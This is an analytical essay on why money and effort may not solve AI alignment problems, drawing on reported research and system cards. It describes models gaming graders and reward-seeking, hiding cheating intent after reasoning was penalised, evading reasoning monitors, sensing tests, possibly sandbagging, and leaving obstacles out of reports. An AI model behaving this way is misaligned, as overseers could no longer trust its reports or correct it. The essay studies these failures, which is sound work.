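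One of the spring's mistakes also damaged a tool for catching other mistakes. Developers look for bad intentions in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. If training rewards depend on that text, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good. Anthropic tries hard to keep rewards from depending on it, but accidentally let them do so in about 8% of training episodes for Mythos Preview, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. This was at least the second such accident, and Anthropic traced it to wrong settings in messy code, so more careful engineering would have prevented it.

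### Models that learn to please the grader

Closing loopholes one at a time would not be enough if a model learned the more general lesson that it should do whatever earns a reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a collaboration between Apollo Research and OpenAI, tests for this. Such testing is difficult because a model trying to please its grader usually acts just like one trying to do what its developer wants. The two behave differently only when they believe that the grader and the developer want different things.

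The researchers therefore gave models false beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers in which the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. They then gave both copies coding tasks that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise. If the model's behaviour doesn't depend on what it believes the grader rewards, the first copy should not break the promise more often than the second.

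They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one training run, which was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

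By the late stage, the model's honesty depended mostly on what it thought the grader wanted. The same trend appeared, on average, across 14 coding tests where the disagreement was over something neutral, such as single or double quotation marks. To check the method, the researchers tried it on models they had trained to please one particular party, and it correctly identified that party in short programming tasks.

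The o3 versions were not products, and safety training might have made them more honest. The strength of the trend also varied from test to test. But Højmark and colleagues explain why the usual remedy for misbehaviour, training the model on more examples of the situation in which it went wrong, might fail. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will get full marks on those examples, so the training has nothing to penalise. The model may learn only that this grader marks down this behaviour.

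OpenAI had a similar result when it penalised a smaller model, o3-mini, for stating in its reasoning that it intended to cheat. Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory* reports that the model went on cheating but stopped stating its intention. Putting ten times as much computing power into that penalty might only have made the model better at concealing its intention.

However, Anthropic found that environments designed to teach good behaviour can substantially reduce both cheating and the pursuit of reward for its own sake. This makes the problem look less hopeless, but the company still has to test whether the tendency has gone, and a model that still does whatever its graders reward could pass that test.

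### Better scores, weaker evidence

GPT-6.2 Astra illustrates this difficulty. OpenAI had unusually strong reasons to get its behaviour right, having cancelled GPT-6.1 seven weeks earlier over dishonesty and unauthorised actions. According to OpenAI's system card, quoted at length in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. They left obstacles out of their reports more often than GPT-6 Astra did, though extra instructions in OpenAI's coding tool substantially reduced this. They were also easier to jailbreak at first, and OpenAI had to adjust which requests they refused.

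Two other results make the scores harder to trust. Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Zvi argues that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground, since he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow. That may be too strong, because the scores would also be similar if the model had become better at noticing tests but its behaviour had not changed. The tests cannot show which is true, and that is a serious problem for a company deciding whether to release the model.

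Results on dangerous abilities were also confusing. Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some of OpenAI's biology tests, while one outside group found large improvements. Zvi suspects that the model recognised the tests and held back, deliberately or not. This is a guess, but a developer needs to rule it out before relying on a low score.

Anthropic has the same difficulty. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic's researchers looked inside Mythos Preview and found that it suspected a test in about 29% of the transcripts they examined, without writing this down. Safety research made it possible to detect these hidden suspicions, so effort has achieved something here. However, knowing that a model suspected a test does not show what it would have done if it hadn't.

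When Anthropic recreated its hacking incidents in simulations, the models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so the company was cautious about what the results implied for real systems. Testing on real systems would be more informative, but it would put other people's computers at risk.

### Doubts among the companies' own staff

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer think their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. The report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Their two main worries were that reinforcement learning can teach models to game their rewards and get around restrictions, and that the most advanced models increasingly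 hide their reasoning or give misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. In some tests, staff found the models difficult or impossible to control.

Some employees thought the companies could fix the problems, while others wanted them to stop training new models. There was also debate about keeping future models for internal use only. One researcher, quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*, expected that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Someone who believes this has little reason to expect much from further fixes, but someone who mainly blames flawed training environments can hope to improve them.

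OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. Both companies were in effect promising more effort. In the replies the press quoted, neither company named a method that would bring the models under control, and Business Today's *Stop training new models* reported that researchers had not yet found a reliable one.

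Two dozen anonymous people are a small part of two companies with thousands of employees, and those who are worried have more reason to talk to a reporter. But they have seen models that outside experts have not. Their account is weak evidence of how common such doubts are, but good evidence that some people close to the work don't expect money alone to solve the problem.

### Effort that comes too late

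Even when a problem has a solution, a developer may run out of time before finding it. Money pays for more researchers and computers, which help when people can work on separate parts at the same time, but much less when each experiment depends on the result of the previous one.

Suppose a safety method needs four rounds of research, each lasting six months and building on the last. A developer that starts when the danger becomes obvious, a year before a catastrophe is possible, will finish a year too late. Ten times the budget would let it try more ideas in each round, but it would still need two years. A modest programme that began a year earlier would have finished on time. In this example, the developer's effort could rise in proportion to the stakes and still fail because it rose too late.

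When OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023, it wrote that controlling AI much smarter than people would require "new scientific and technical breakthroughs", in a passage that MIRI quotes. If a company began a similar four-year programme in December 2026, it would finish at the end of 2030, with no guarantee of a breakthrough by then.

Still, a developer can't do all the work early. Højmark and colleagues could study how the tendency to seek a grader's approval grows during training only once a model had it, and safety research on the chatbots of 2022 might have missed the problem. Late effort can also succeed when the job is mostly engineering. Anthropic rebuilt its system of training environments in about a month, with staff who had been building tools to detect cheating since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025.

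A pause adds lead time more directly than a larger budget does, because it postpones the deadline. But the pauses so far have been short. Six weeks is enough to secure a computer network, but it covers only a quarter of one round in the hypothetical research programme.

The strongest reply to the lead-time argument is that AI can shorten the rounds. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that autonomous agents had done better than human researchers on an open safety problem, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and built on the results. If AI cut each round in the example from six months to one, a developer that started a year before the danger would finish eight months ahead of it. Safety effort could then rise late and very fast, as long as the developer gave the work enough computing power.

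But the agents would have to be trustworthy, and their known faults are especially harmful in research. A model that leaves obstacles out of its reports may present a failed experiment as a success. One that tailors its work to please its grader may produce the safety result that its employer hopes for. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 system card warns that a model could alter test results or mislead researchers about experiments, in work that looks ordinary and causes no immediate harm. If such work passed review, it could weaken the safeguards on later models. Redwood Research adds that human oversight becomes "spread thin" as AI does more of the labour.

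This objection is more serious when the agent's work is harder for people to check. If an agent finds a way out of a sandbox, engineers can repeat the escape and close the hole without having to trust the agent. They can also measure whether a new filter stops more attacks. But if an agent concludes that the next model will behave well when nobody is watching, its human colleagues cannot check this by testing the model, which is why they needed help with the question.
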